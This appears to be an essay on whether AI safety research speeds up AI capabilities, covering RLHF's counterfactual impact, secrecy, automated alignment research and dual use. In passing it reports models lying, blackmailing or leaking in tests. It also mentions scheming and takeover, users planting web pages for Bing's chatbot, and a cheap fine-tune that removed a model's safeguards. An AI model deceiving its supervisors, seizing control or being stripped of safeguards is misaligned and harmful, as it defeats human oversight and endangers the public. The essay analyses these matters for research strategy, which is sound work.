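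How strongly a safety benchmark correlates with capability can depend on how researchers score the same answers. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks a model to read records of what AI agents did and decide which were unsafe. Across 20 models, R-Judge's usual summary score, F1, had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly passes as harmless, had a correlation of only 0.16. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would still get an F1 of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models with valid results.

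Wang and colleagues also got misleading results from small samples. The correlation between specificity and MMLU had been 0.85 with their first nine models. Scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, had a correlation of −0.64 with seven models, but this apparent trade-off vanished with 18. *Safetywashing* used 26 chat models, which is better than seven but still a modest sample, especially since models from the same family tend to have similar results.

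Later evidence better supports the broad distinction between knowledge and behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of whether models acting as agents tend towards dangerous behaviour, reported a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's user rating on Chatbot Arena. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.44 between models' scores on two knowledge tests and their avoidance of blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios. Advances in general capability do not seem to improve behaviour, so some safety projects could pass the strict version of the test.

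### What a correlation leaves out

None of these correlations measures what a particular project caused. Suppose large models are better at refusing malicious requests because the companies that can afford large models also pay for more safety training. Refusal and capability would then be highly correlated, even if the safety training had added nothing to capability. Conversely, a new training method might make a model both harder to jailbreak and much better at programming. Jailbreak resistance was negatively correlated with capability across the 2024 chat models, so someone who relied on that figure would not expect the method to improve programming.

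Ren and colleagues were judging metrics, so it made sense to compare many models. To judge a project, researchers need the comparison Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended, between a model that has received the technique and an otherwise identical model that has not. Ren and colleagues distrust rules that tell everyone to hold the model constant, because later researchers tend to ignore them. That is a reasonable worry about a field's habits, but not a reason to avoid the comparison when assessing one project.

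The before-and-after comparison also misses indirect effects. A technique that only stops a chatbot from insulting people would pass the strict test, because the chatbot would be no better at mathematics or programming. But the technique could still speed up the industry by making the chatbot easier to sell, as Nielsen argues RLHF did. Assessing that claim requires estimating what the industry would have done without RLHF.

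### What RLHF added

In the usual form of RLHF, developers first train a language model to imitate good answers written by people. The model then produces several answers to each of many prompts, and human raters choose the ones they prefer. The developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers a rater would like. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores.

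In 2022 OpenAI compared the original GPT-3 with InstructGPT, its name for versions of GPT-3 that had gone through this process. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original, which had 175 billion. The original GPT-3 was a base model, so it often failed to do what a user asked. The extra training made existing abilities much easier to use, though the small model did not know more than the large one. This still counts as an advance in capability under the definition that Guest and colleagues use, because the system does better on a set of tasks.

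RLHF's effect on the world should be judged against what OpenAI would have done without it, rather than against the original GPT-3. OpenAI would presumably have tried something else to make its models follow instructions. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and led the team for part of that time, argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that imitation learning worked nearly as well. OpenAI later trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the model answers that reviewers rated highest, and used reinforcement learning for text-davinci-003. In the comments, Christiano wrote that comparisons he had seen suggested "real but modest" differences between the two models.

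Other commenters were less sure that the difference was modest. One had tried small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 with unimpressive results, and found ChatGPT qualitatively better at dialogue on the day of its release. Another noted that the two davinci models might have been initially trained on different data, which would spoil the comparison. Some people also regard imitation of highly rated answers as a form of reinforcement learning. If they are right, both models had received a kind of RLHF, and the difference between them reflects only part of its effect.

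### Whether others would have done it anyway

Christiano's main defence was that RLHF would have been developed without safety researchers. He thought it had little commercial importance when his team developed it, and that more people would have had a reason to do the same work as its importance grew. He argued that safety researchers were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up, so any progress they caused by accident was probably a small part of the total. He thought the team of John Schulman, another OpenAI researcher, had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning, and Christiano believed he would have turned to language models after GPT-3 anyway. Without RLHF, Christiano thought, cruder methods would most likely have worked equally well.

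A critic in the comments doubted this, saying that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system by the time of ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, many of whose staff had come from OpenAI. Schulman had safety motives too, so he might have avoided RLHF if people had argued forcefully enough that it removed an obstacle to selling language models. The critic also recalled defenders of RLHF saying in earlier conversations that the work was valuable partly because nobody else was likely to do it.

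This last complaint matters because the defence applies to benefits as well as harms. In the comments under Christiano's post, another reader argued that if people would have done RLHF anyway, Christiano's work on it must have been neutral at best. He answered that doing things sooner and differently matters, and that this is the main effect anything has in science and engineering. That seems right, but if safety researchers got RLHF two years early, the people who wanted to build products with it did too, so nobody can claim the full benefit of an early start while treating the harm as inevitable.

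Christiano wanted to start on RLHF early so that he could move on to harder methods, such as debate between AI systems, for cases where people cannot easily judge a model's answers. He admitted in the comments that most of this follow-up work had not gone well with GPT-3 and seemed to have started working only later. He had expected these methods to become interesting on models about a hundred times smaller than they required. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and worked on other things in the meantime. He called this the most compelling argument against the work's impact.

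### Whether holding back stores up a jump

Christiano also doubted that a delay would have been worth much. He argued that if developers had avoided RLHF, people would have kept underestimating language models. This would have created an overhang, which in this debate means a gap between what AI systems can already do and what people realise they can do. Progress would have been slower for a while, then faster and more abrupt once people noticed their mistake. Spending would also have risen from a lower base. He preferred a world in which training the first transformative AI system costs $10 billion to one in which it costs $1 billion, presumably because the cheaper world leaves more room for a sudden increase.

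He expected most effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous, so in his view slowing progress early is worth less than slowing it near the end. He estimated that the overhang would cancel most of the benefit of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF. He compared the strategy to opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes would turn the public against new ones.

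Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (mid-February 2023) replied to both arguments. Markets become efficient only when well-informed people compete hard to make them so, and Conjecture thought this was not true of machine learning before ChatGPT, because few researchers worked at the cutting edge and they faced little commercial pressure. An idea that looks obvious to a safety researcher may therefore go unused for years, as chain-of-thought prompting did. Conjecture also held that capabilities work done in the name of alignment needs an overwhelming case, because money and prestige make it easy to find plausible excuses for it.

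Conjecture answered the point about overhangs by arguing that finding out what existing models can do itself advances capabilities. Once developers know about an ability, they build it into the next model from the beginning. Nobody has a theory of which abilities are safe in which model, so each discovery is also a risk. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that removing an overhang has no downside, but it does not quite answer Christiano's argument. He accepted that RLHF speeds up progress in the short run but claimed that progress would be correspondingly slower later, and Conjecture gave little reason to reject that claim.

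Conjecture described progress as a curve that looks exponential until a line of research is exhausted, and concluded that a slight push early on could bring catastrophe significantly closer. Suppose, though, that capability, on some scale, doubles every 26 weeks, and that a discovery raises it by 10% today. The discovery saves the time the field would have taken to improve by 10%, which is 26 × log₂(1.1), or about 3.6 weeks. Every later level of capability, including the catastrophic one, also arrives 3.6 weeks early. The gap in capability between the histories with and without the discovery keeps growing, but the head start stays at 3.6 weeks unless the discovery also makes later progress faster, for example by attracting money and people who would otherwise have stayed away. So Conjecture's argument about compounding depends largely on the argument about investment.

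### What later events bear on

ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its launch, according to a UBS estimate reported by Reuters. Christiano's critic had valued ChatGPT's effect at roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and raised the estimate by half after seeing this figure. The growth is good evidence that ChatGPT mattered, but little evidence of how much RLHF contributed to its success, because ChatGPT was also free and easy to use. Christiano thought that these features and the public's ignorance of recent progress mattered far more than RLHF.

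He also guessed that the public would have caught up by the release of GPT-4 even without ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about fifteen weeks after ChatGPT, so if he is right, ChatGPT sped this up by about fifteen weeks at most. But OpenAI offered GPT-4 to the public through ChatGPT, which was already famous, so we can't infer from GPT-4's reception how the public would have reacted to it without ChatGPT.

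The critic treated Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, as a natural experiment in doing without RLHF. One outside guess was that Microsoft had used supervised training on chat transcripts but no RLHF, and the critic called the result economically unviable. Christiano replied that Microsoft seemed to have trained Sydney badly, because it repeated itself a great deal while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had been through RLHF in his sense. Another commenter pointed out that Sydney could search the web and that some users deliberately planted pages for it to find. Because Sydney differed in so many ways besides RLHF, the episode is weak evidence about RLHF. It supports one commenter's guess that RLHF does more to prevent terrible answers, which a large company worries about most, than to produce good ones.

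Other companies soon adopted RLHF. Meta, for example, used it for the chat versions of its Llama 2 models in July 2023. This fits Christiano's prediction that people would use RLHF once it mattered commercially, but it fits the critic's account just as well, because a company that copies a competitor's successful method might not have developed it on its own.

Another part of Christiano's case has held up better. He expected more advanced systems to display kinds of deception that researchers could study, and they have. *The MASK Benchmark* records leading models lying under pressure, and Wang and colleagues compared 21 models on their willingness to blackmail or leak. So there is useful safety work to do on stronger models. It is much harder to say whether RLHF left researchers with more or less time for that work, because the answer depends on how quickly investment would have grown without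 ChatGPT.

### Gross and counterfactual acceleration in weeks

By the end of their exchange, Christiano and his critic were closer than they had seemed. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion to a total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, an increase of 2% to 5%. He thought this might bring AGI (artificial general intelligence) forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Taking everything into account, he estimated that releasing ChatGPT brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because the critic thought the extra money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending and gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

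These numbers are guesses about ChatGPT as a whole. The critic credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, so RLHF's share would be at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought ChatGPT's effect would have been very similar with supervised training on good dialogues, so he would give RLHF a much smaller share of a smaller total. In a footnote added much later, he guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

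Such estimates can differ even when people agree about how useful a technique is. Suppose, as an invented example, that dangerous AI is 100 weeks away at the current rate of progress, and that a safety team has a training method that would make progress 25% faster once published. If the team publishes now, dangerous AI arrives in 100 ÷ 1.25 = 80 weeks. If the team keeps quiet, a company will discover the method in 20 weeks. The field makes 20 weeks of progress at the old rate, then covers the remaining 80 weeks' worth in 64 weeks, so dangerous AI arrives in week 84.

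| What happens | Dangerous AI arrives in |
|---|---|
| Nobody ever finds the method | 100 weeks |
| A company finds it in week 20 | 84 weeks |
| The safety team publishes it now | 80 weeks |

The gross acceleration from publication is 20 weeks, measured against a world in which nobody ever has the method. Only the counterfactual acceleration of four weeks matters for premise (1), since the other 16 weeks would have been lost even without publication. The safety team's colleagues also get the method 20 weeks sooner, which may be worth more than the four weeks, but deciding that requires weighing benefit against harm.

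The argument about investment raises the four-week estimate, and the argument about overhangs lowers it. Suppose that early publication attracts investors who would otherwise never have come, and that from week 20 they make progress another 5% faster. Dangerous AI then arrives in about 77 weeks, and the counterfactual acceleration is nearly seven weeks. Suppose instead that there are no such investors, but that a late discovery causes a rush, so that progress after week 20 is 30% faster than the original rate rather than 25%. If the team keeps quiet, dangerous AI then arrives in week 81 or 82, and early publication brings it forward by only about a week and a half. The harm is more than four times as large in the first case as in the second, although the cases differ only by modest changes in assumptions that nobody can check.

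Conjecture's warning that small accelerations add up also applies to the example. If two safety teams have the method and are both ready to publish today, each can truthfully say that its own decision makes no difference, because the other team will publish anyway. But if both keep quiet, the world gains four weeks. Adding up individual effects can also exaggerate the harm. One of Christiano's commenters gave the example of two co-founders who each would not have started a company without the other, where crediting each with the whole company counts it twice. The viability standard applies to agendas, so the right comparison is with a world in which everyone working on the agenda stops, and "someone else would do it" is a good defence only if that person works outside the agenda.

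## When a harm counts as unavoidable

Researchers don't need to drop a project if they can change it so that it no longer does serious harm. The argument for dropping an agenda therefore relies on its second premise, that the harm is unavoidable. Critics can mean at least three things by "unavoidable", and only two of them justify dropping an agenda permanently.

### Three meanings of "unavoidable"

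A harm may be inseparable from the benefit because the same feature of the work produces both. For example, Kees and Janus believed that the properties that would make an automated alignment researcher useful are also properties of a dangerous agent.

A harm can also count as unavoidable when it is separable from the benefit, but only by giving up most of that benefit. For example, a tool might be safe if only five trusted people used it, but its value might lie in helping five hundred. Restricting it to those five would prevent the harm but leave about a hundredth of the benefit. If the restriction removed only a tenth of the benefit, the harm would be avoidable and the team would have to accept the loss.

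Finally, a harm may be unsolved, which means only that nobody has found a way to avoid it yet. This was once true of every safety problem that people have since solved.

If a harm is inseparable from the work, waiting won't help, so it makes sense to drop the agenda for good. The same is true of a harm that is impractical to avoid, if the difficulty comes from the nature of the work. If the difficulty comes from something temporary, such as a shortage of secure computers, it may ease later and somebody could take the agenda up again. An unsolved harm justifies only suspending the dangerous part of the work while people look for a solution. In 1974, for example, a group of molecular biologists called for a voluntary halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists agreed on containment rules at the Asilomar conference in 1975, and most of the work resumed. If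 they had treated the risks as permanently unavoidable, they would have given up the method that later produced cheap human insulin.

Under the rule of proof described earlier, a harm counts as unavoidable unless there is a convincing plan for avoiding it. The lack of a plan shows only that the problem is unsolved, so on its own it supports suspending the agenda, not abandoning it. To show that researchers should abandon the agenda, a critic has to identify the feature that produces both the benefit and the harm, or show that capable people have tried hard to separate the two and failed. Somebody also has to keep working on the problem during a suspension, or the agenda will end up abandoned without anyone having decided to abandon it.

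Researchers who worry about capabilities externalities usually try to avoid them by choosing work that helps only safety, keeping their results secret, or waiting until others have developed the capabilities.

### Teaching AI systems philosophy

In 2026, several researchers proposed making AI systems better at questions whose answers are hard to check, such as those in philosophy or long-term strategy. They hoped this would help safety research much more than capabilities research.

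One version of the idea appears in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny published in February 2026. They expect people may eventually have to let AI systems do nearly all the work of making later systems safe, because human researchers will be too slow. If so, they would prefer to rely on the weakest systems that can do the job, because more capable systems are harder to supervise and more likely to scheme, that is, to pretend to be aligned while secretly pursuing their own goals.

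A system may be excellent at programming long before it has good judgement about safety. AI companies have strong reasons to improve skills that sell and that they can measure quickly, and skill at philosophy is hard to sell and hard to measure quickly. Redwood Research adds that a company might not want a model with very good judgement, because the model might tell staff that the company had been reckless. If nobody deliberately works on philosophy and safety judgement, developers may have to wait for a much more powerful system before they can rely on it for safety research.

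Training AI in skills such as philosophy could leave more time for automated safety research before AI becomes dangerous, even if dangerous AI arrived sooner. Suppose, as an invented example, that without this training AI could take over all safety research in 36 months and seize power in 40, which leaves four months for automated safety research. If the training moved the first date to month 28 and the second to month 37, automated safety research would have nine months instead of four, but dangerous AI would arrive three months earlier.

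Whether this is a good trade depends on the plan. Someone who expects AI systems to do most of the safety research gains five months, while someone campaigning for an international pause, or developing equipment to check that countries respect one, loses three months. Better AI systems may not make up for that loss, since the companies with the most computing power would also have the best AI lobbyists. Redwood Research wants to avoid hastening the dangerous date but concedes that some general acceleration "might be unavoidable".

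Wei Dai's *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, also from 2026, instead aims to make AI systems better at strategy. A system that was good enough at it might recognise that it was too dangerous for AI systems to keep building better AI systems, and help people arrange a worldwide pause. Dai had previously hoped that aligned systems with better philosophical judgement would help people through the arrival of more powerful AI, but came to think this judgement might be too hard to produce. Good strategy may be easier to teach, because people have a clearer idea of what it is and developers already train simpler forms of it.

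Dai warns that making AI systems better strategists could backfire if they are misaligned, because they would also be better at taking over. This harm looks inseparable from the benefit, since a system can use the same planning ability for either purpose. Dai therefore recommends the work only to people who are fairly confident that systems of roughly human ability will be aligned. Some commenters expected strategic ability to improve along with general capabilities anyway. Another pointed out that many people already understand the danger of building superintelligence now but can't get the rest of the world to stop, so better advice might change little.

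### The overlap with capabilities research

The main objection to both proposals is that AI systems are bad at alignment research and at AI research for many of the same reasons. They form beliefs on weak evidence, reason poorly about messy problems and become unreliable when there is no answer key. A training method that fixed any of these faults would be at least as useful to a company trying to automate its own research as it would be to alignment researchers.

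Redwood Research tries to limit the problem by distinguishing narrow skills from general usefulness. It favours work on philosophy and wisdom, and says that successful work on general usefulness would clearly speed up AI progress. But its proposed methods make the distinction difficult to maintain. It suggests training models on related tasks that people can score, such as forecasting, and running experiments to find which kinds of training carry over to conceptual work. It expects a good deal of carry-over by the time models are capable enough to take charge of safety research. The plan depends on skills spreading from tasks people can score to tasks they can't, and those skills are unlikely to spread only to philosophy. Researchers have found that training on logic puzzles can improve a model's results on unrelated mathematics tests.

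Harm would also be unavoidable if safety research needed AI systems that learn as efficiently as human experts, who can learn a great deal from a few examples. Safety research may need this ability because it has so little data. But a system with this ability could also train on far more data than anyone sees in a lifetime, so it would probably become superhuman at many things very quickly. The same ability would therefore make the system both useful and extremely dangerous. Redwood Research guesses that systems can do safety research without this ability but is not confident.

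The harm is unsolved, but nobody has shown that it is inseparable. Researchers could run the comparison that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended, testing a model on both philosophy and machine-learning research before and after training it in philosophical reasoning. If philosophy improved a lot and machine-learning research hardly at all, the supposed overlap would look much less serious. If several different methods always improved both, it would be reasonable to call the harm inseparable. Grading the philosophy would be hard because nobody has an answer key. The researchers would also have to decide in advance who could see the method, because a successful experiment might produce the technique that the critics fear.

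### The example of chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting shows how misleading a technique's first use can be. A language model writes its output a small piece at a time, with limited calculation for each piece, so it can do little calculation if it has to answer a hard question immediately. If the user asks it to "think step by step", it writes down intermediate results that it can use in later steps. Somebody who wanted more careful answers to philosophical questions might well have thought of this technique and considered it harmless.

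The technique turned out to help with arithmetic, planning, programming and much else. Companies then trained models to reason at length before answering, and these "reasoning models" were a major advance in capabilities. The technique helps because a model can use its own intermediate results, in programming as much as in philosophy, so nobody could have separated the benefit from the externality, even by wording the instruction more carefully.

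People have tried many ways of prompting language models, and most didn't lead to a new generation of AI systems. Chain-of-thought prompting is famous because it did, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. It also helped safety, because people can sometimes read a model's written reasoning and notice that something is wrong. Redwood Research lists keeping this reasoning legible among its possible ways of aligning later systems. Even so, the example is a good reason to distrust an assurance that a technique is safe because its inventors only want to use it for philosophy.

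### Three claims that fit badly together

People who want to improve philosophical reasoning sometimes reply that a small safety team is very unlikely to speed up the whole AI industry. Companies have spent billions of dollars making models more capable, so they have presumably found the easy improvements already. But the same people tend to say that philosophical reasoning is a neglected area where a small team could make rapid progress.

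These claims are hard to combine with the overlap described above:

1. A small team can make models much better at reasoning without checkable answers.
2. Better reasoning of this kind also improves general capabilities.
3. Companies have already found the easy ways to improve general capabilities.

If (1) and (2) are true, the team has found an easy way to improve general capabilities that the companies missed, so (3) is false. Someone who gives up (1) has little reason to do the work, though it would be harmless apart from the wasted time and money. Someone who gives up (2) needs a way to separate the skills that help safety from the rest, and nobody has demonstrated one. Someone who gives up (3) accepts that the work could do harm. We also have some independent reason to doubt (3). As Conjecture argued in the dispute over RLHF, a field can overlook good ideas when few informed people are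 looking for them.

The three claims can all be true, though, because overlap comes in degrees. A method might make a model 30% better at philosophy and 1% better at machine-learning research. The companies could then have missed a large gain in philosophy without missing an important gain in research. A defender could accept all three by saying that the overlap in (2) is small, which is reasonable but needs a measurement to support it.

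The benefit is also uncertain, which matters because avoiding a harm gives up too much only if it gives up most of the benefit. A model that is good at philosophy won't help if nobody can trust it. Current models flatter their users and sometimes lie, and Redwood Research mostly assumes in its plan that developers have dealt with scheming by other means. If trust is the main obstacle, better philosophy will achieve little by itself, and ordinary progress may make models good at philosophy by the time the trust problem is solved.

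The benefit also depends on the companies. Better philosophical reasoning lets a careful developer stop at a smaller, less dangerous model and hand over safety research sooner. But a developer that trains the largest model it can before some deadline will get an equally large model that reasons better about how to deceive its supervisors. The technique could therefore reduce the danger at one company and increase it at another, and the safety team that invented it would have no control over which company used it.

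### Keeping results secret

If a team can't find work that helps only safety, it might try to keep its results away from people who would misuse them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in November 2018 that it would keep the results of its new research private unless it had a specific reason to release them. MIRI worried that a better understanding of intelligence would speed up capabilities. It also wanted its researchers to be able to think without asking at every step whether an idea would be safe to share.

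In December 2020 MIRI reported that the research it had kept secret had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. The secrecy may still have worked, since little of the research seems to have become public. But outsiders can't tell how much danger the secrecy prevented, or whether criticism from other researchers would have exposed the problems sooner. They also can't learn much from the failure, so another team might spend years on the same ideas.

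The unpublished work may still be useful for testing AI systems. Redwood Research suggests asking them to reproduce or improve on private research by MIRI and by the Center on Long-Term Risk, another research group. When a model does well on a published problem, the answer may have been in its training data. This is much less likely if the answer has never been public.

Most researchers who worry about publication want a less strict policy than MIRI's. In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan were concerned that a better understanding of neural networks would suggest ways to make them more capable. They concluded that there was no general answer, because whether to publish depends on how much a finding helps alignment compared with capabilities. They recommended publishing findings with little capabilities potential widely, and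 at first sharing the others with only a few trusted people and organisations.

The case for openness is strong in a young field like interpretability. Public work attracts new researchers and lets independent groups find mistakes. A false result can be worse than no result if a company relies on it to decide that a model is safe. Companies that build dangerous systems also need to know about safety methods, such as ways to detect deception in the models they train, for those methods to protect anyone. Yet these companies are also the most likely to use the findings to build stronger models. Even if a safety team inside a large AI company keeps a discovery from the public, it can still give that discovery to the developer best able to exploit it.

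Secrecy becomes less reliable as more people share the secret. Suppose, as an invented example, that each person who knows a result has a 3% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. The probability that *n* people all keep the secret for *t* years is then 0.97ⁿᵗ. With five people, it is about 86% after one year and 74% after two. With twenty people, it is about 54% after one year and 30% after two. The trade-off is that each additional researcher who could benefit from the result could also reveal it.

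Some results are much easier to keep secret than others. A competitor who hears that a laboratory has a better interpretability tool may still need a year to build one. But a competitor who had heard only that models do better when they write out their reasoning would have known nearly everything about chain-of-thought prompting. Secrecy therefore works worst for simple, general ideas, which may also be the ones that improve capabilities most.

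Secrecy is most promising when a small group can obtain most of the benefit, for example by using a private set of tests to check models before release. It is much less promising for an agenda meant to help a whole field understand neural networks. In that case, avoiding the harm through secrecy may well sacrifice too much of the benefit, as could have happened with cyborgism's barriers.

### Waiting until the capabilities arrive

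Researchers can also avoid advancing a capability by waiting until companies have developed it for their own reasons. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended this to safety researchers in general. Waiting is especially relevant to automated alignment research, which needs AI systems capable enough to do the work of human researchers.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues for automating alignment research in a 2025 essay. He worries that AI systems will speed up capabilities research while safety research still depends on a few slow humans. He wants people to aim first for what Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, called an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), which Carlsmith uses to mean an AI system that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence directly, and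 it could then help with the rest of the work. Carlsmith points out that nobody expects human researchers to build superintelligence without AI help, so it would be odd to expect them to solve alignment without it.

He also expects that any AI capable of taking control away from people would be capable of expert alignment research. If so, somebody will probably have systems that can do this research for at least a short period before a loss of control. Safety researchers would need to get these systems to do the research safely, but would not need to make them more capable. Redwood Research is less sure. It considers an early takeover unlikely, but thinks a system might be able to seize power before it could do all the work that safety requires. Much of the case for training AI systems in philosophy depends on who is right, because there is less reason to speed up their progress in philosophy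 if they will become good enough at it in time anyway.

To automate alignment research, people have to be able to tell good research from bad. Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people judge it. In "number-go-up" research, they only check whether a score has improved. In normal science, they judge experiments, predictions and proofs. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, they can do little except think about the argument. Capabilities research has many scores to improve, so companies may automate it before alignment research. Much alignment work is normal science, which Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating. He suggests starting there and using the automated researchers to develop better ways of checking conceptual work.

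This order is sensible, but the conceptual work might then start very late, and some of it may be impossible to do quickly. A problem might take one person 12 years because each step depends on the one before. Ten thousand people could not finish it in a week. AI systems that think 50 times as fast as a person, a speed Redwood Research uses as an illustration, would need about three months. If the work has six steps and people take two weeks to check each, the total is nearly six months. A company with a one-month lead over a careless competitor would not have time for this, even with a hundred thousand copies of the system.

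People could save time by checking less, but then they would have to trust the systems with conceptual research, which is the hardest kind to check. Waiting therefore works best for research that people can verify quickly or that many systems can do in parallel, and worst for long chains of philosophical reasoning, so human researchers have good reason to begin on those now. People also have to develop ways of testing automated researchers before relying on them, and can't leave all of that work to the systems that need testing. Carlsmith accepts that time may run out even if people build an alignment MVP, and says restraint in developing capabilities remains extremely important.

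Waiting for the model doesn't remove every externality either. To automate alignment research, a team needs software that lets a model propose an experiment, run it and judge the result. A company could use much of the same software for capabilities research, where results are easier to score. The safety team might therefore have shown the company how to automate that research, even without making the model more capable.

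### Whether understanding is always dual use

Nielsen offers a much broader reason to think some harms are unavoidable. He writes that "Deep understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use." His example is quantum mechanics, which contributed to semiconductors, new materials and much of modern medicine, but also helped lead to nuclear weapons. He thinks we could not have had these benefits without the danger. He expects AI systems that discover important truths to discover related dangerous ones too. If he is right, a very large part of science cannot provide its benefits without the harm.

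Nielsen argues that alignment does not solve this problem because other people can build systems without the same restrictions. Developers can agree fairly easily on what it means to understand the world better, but they have to keep negotiating what a model should refuse to do. Restrictions can also be cheap to remove. Nielsen cites an experiment in which Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues spent a few hundred dollars on further training to make a publicly available model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. He concludes that much alignment work makes powerful AI easier to sell and brings dangerous technologies closer, while doing little to defend the world against them.

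This doesn't apply equally to all alignment work. A test of whether a chatbot lies to its users reveals very little about viruses or bombs. Anyone who argues that the test still does harm by making the chatbot more profitable is relying on Nielsen's claim about markets and needs evidence about sales and investment.

That claim also partly undermines the charge of harm. Nielsen says companies will pay for most alignment work because it improves their products, so additional people should usually work on something else, such as governance. But if companies would get the work done anyway, one more researcher makes little difference, good or bad. This is a reason to choose a different career, but it doesn't show that the researcher's current work does serious harm.

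People can often prevent a harm after the discovery that makes it possible, which is the best reply to the claim about understanding. Nobody can undo the discovery of quantum mechanics, but a nuclear weapon also requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments can guard. Nielsen reports that at least two people have produced plausible designs for home-made nuclear weapons, but that as far as anyone knows nobody has built one, perhaps because the material is so hard to get. Governments could similarly require companies that make DNA to check orders for parts of dangerous viruses. So people can prevent most of the harm from some knowledge even if it is permanently dual use.

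Nielsen calls a version of this reply the best sceptical response to his position. He agrees that people usually let a technology develop and deal with problems as they appear, and that this has worked for thousands of innovations. But he doubts it will keep working if AI produces new dangers faster than institutions can respond. So he and the sceptics disagree mainly about how quickly people can build defences, which nobody can settle by examining the idea of dual use.

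The viability standard also depends on who can build the necessary controls. An alignment team can withhold a paper, but it can't guard the world's uranium or inspect every DNA order. If the controls already exist, or somebody is about to introduce them, the team can reasonably include them in its plan. Otherwise, it may have to suspend the dangerous part of its work until they exist.

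## How convincing a plan against harm must be

A team with a plan to avoid a harm still has to persuade other people that the plan will work. The difficulty depends on the standard of proof (how strong the evidence must be) and the burden of proof (who loses if the evidence is inconclusive). Both matter a great deal for alignment agendas because the evidence about their side effects is usually weak.

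### Plausible, convincing and overwhelming

Suppose an interpretability team promises to share its dual-use findings only with trusted colleagues. The plan is plausible, since it could work and nobody has shown that it won't. It would be convincing if a well-informed person with no stake in the project looked hard for faults and still expected it to work. To make it convincing, the team might name the colleagues, explain why each needs the findings, and invite an outside security group to spend a month trying to steal them. The case for the plan would be overwhelming if hardly any reasonable doubt remained, perhaps because similar arrangements had held for years elsewhere and a leak would do little damage anyway. Courts make a similar distinction when they require only a balance of probabilities in civil cases but proof beyond reasonable doubt in criminal ones.

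How convincing a plan must be depends partly on how large the possible harm is compared with the benefit. Suppose a project brings a benefit *B* if its plan works and does a net harm *H* if the plan fails. On average, going ahead does more good than harm only if the probability that the plan works is greater than *H*/(*H* + *B*). This threshold is 50% if the harm and the benefit are equally large, 90% if the harm is nine times as large, and 99% if it is 99 times as large. Two people who agree about how likely a plan is to work can therefore disagree about whether it is good enough, because one expects a failure to be much worse.

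### Who has to prove what

The viability standard requires the proposers to give a plan against a serious harm only after a critic has named the harm and given some evidence for how the project would cause it. Once the proposers have answered, the critic has to find a fault in the plan rather than repeat the original worry.

If a critic says only that training models in philosophical reasoning might speed up AI, the researchers proposing it have nothing specific to answer. But if the critic adds that training on logic puzzles has improved models' scores on unrelated mathematics tests, that describes a way the harm could happen and gives evidence for its first step. The researchers then owe a reply, such as a measurement showing that their own training hardly changes a model's ability to do machine-learning research.

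The burden of proof matters most when neither side has any evidence, because it then decides the outcome before anyone has examined the agenda. For example, nobody knew how much Loom sped up research. Its makers would have had to stop if they were required to show that it was safe, but could have continued if their critics were required to show that it was dangerous.

### Conjecture's demand for an overwhelming case

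In the dispute over RLHF, Conjecture demanded an overwhelming case for any work that advances capabilities in the name of alignment. It wrote, "Being merely convincing (or even worse, just plausible) isn't enough".

The argument starts from the claim that speeding up public progress towards AGI is obviously bad, at least for anyone who thinks unaligned AGI has more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe. Most people accept that obviously bad acts, such as stealing, are sometimes necessary, but they demand much stronger evidence than usual before agreeing that a particular act is. Conjecture adds two reasons for suspicion. People can gain investment, publications and prestige by finding arguments for capabilities work, and any one group can do this work without the consent of the others.

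The comparison with stealing is reasonable when a project would help by making models more capable, as when researchers train models in philosophy. It is less fair to a team that studies how models deceive people and might, as a side effect, teach somebody to build a stronger model. A thief certainly takes something from somebody, but critics and defenders of this team disagree about whether its work will do any serious harm, so calling the work obviously bad assumes the critics are right.

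The point about money and prestige is stronger, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of all proposed projects are good, and supporters of a good project can produce a plausible argument for it 95% of the time. If supporters of a bad project can do so only 20% of the time, a plausible argument raises the probability that a project is good from 50% to about 83%. But if money and prestige keep people searching until they find an argument, supporters of bad projects may succeed 80% of the time. A plausible argument then raises the probability to only about 54%.

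This is a good reason to distrust plausible arguments, so researchers need evidence that is hard to produce for a bad project, such as a measurement by people who gain nothing from the result, rather than more arguments. Incentives also vary by workplace. At a charity whose donors are afraid of AI, a researcher may do better by avoiding anything that looks like capabilities work, and a critic may build a reputation by finding harm in other people's projects, so critics with something to gain deserve the same suspicion as proposers.

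### The unilateralist's curse

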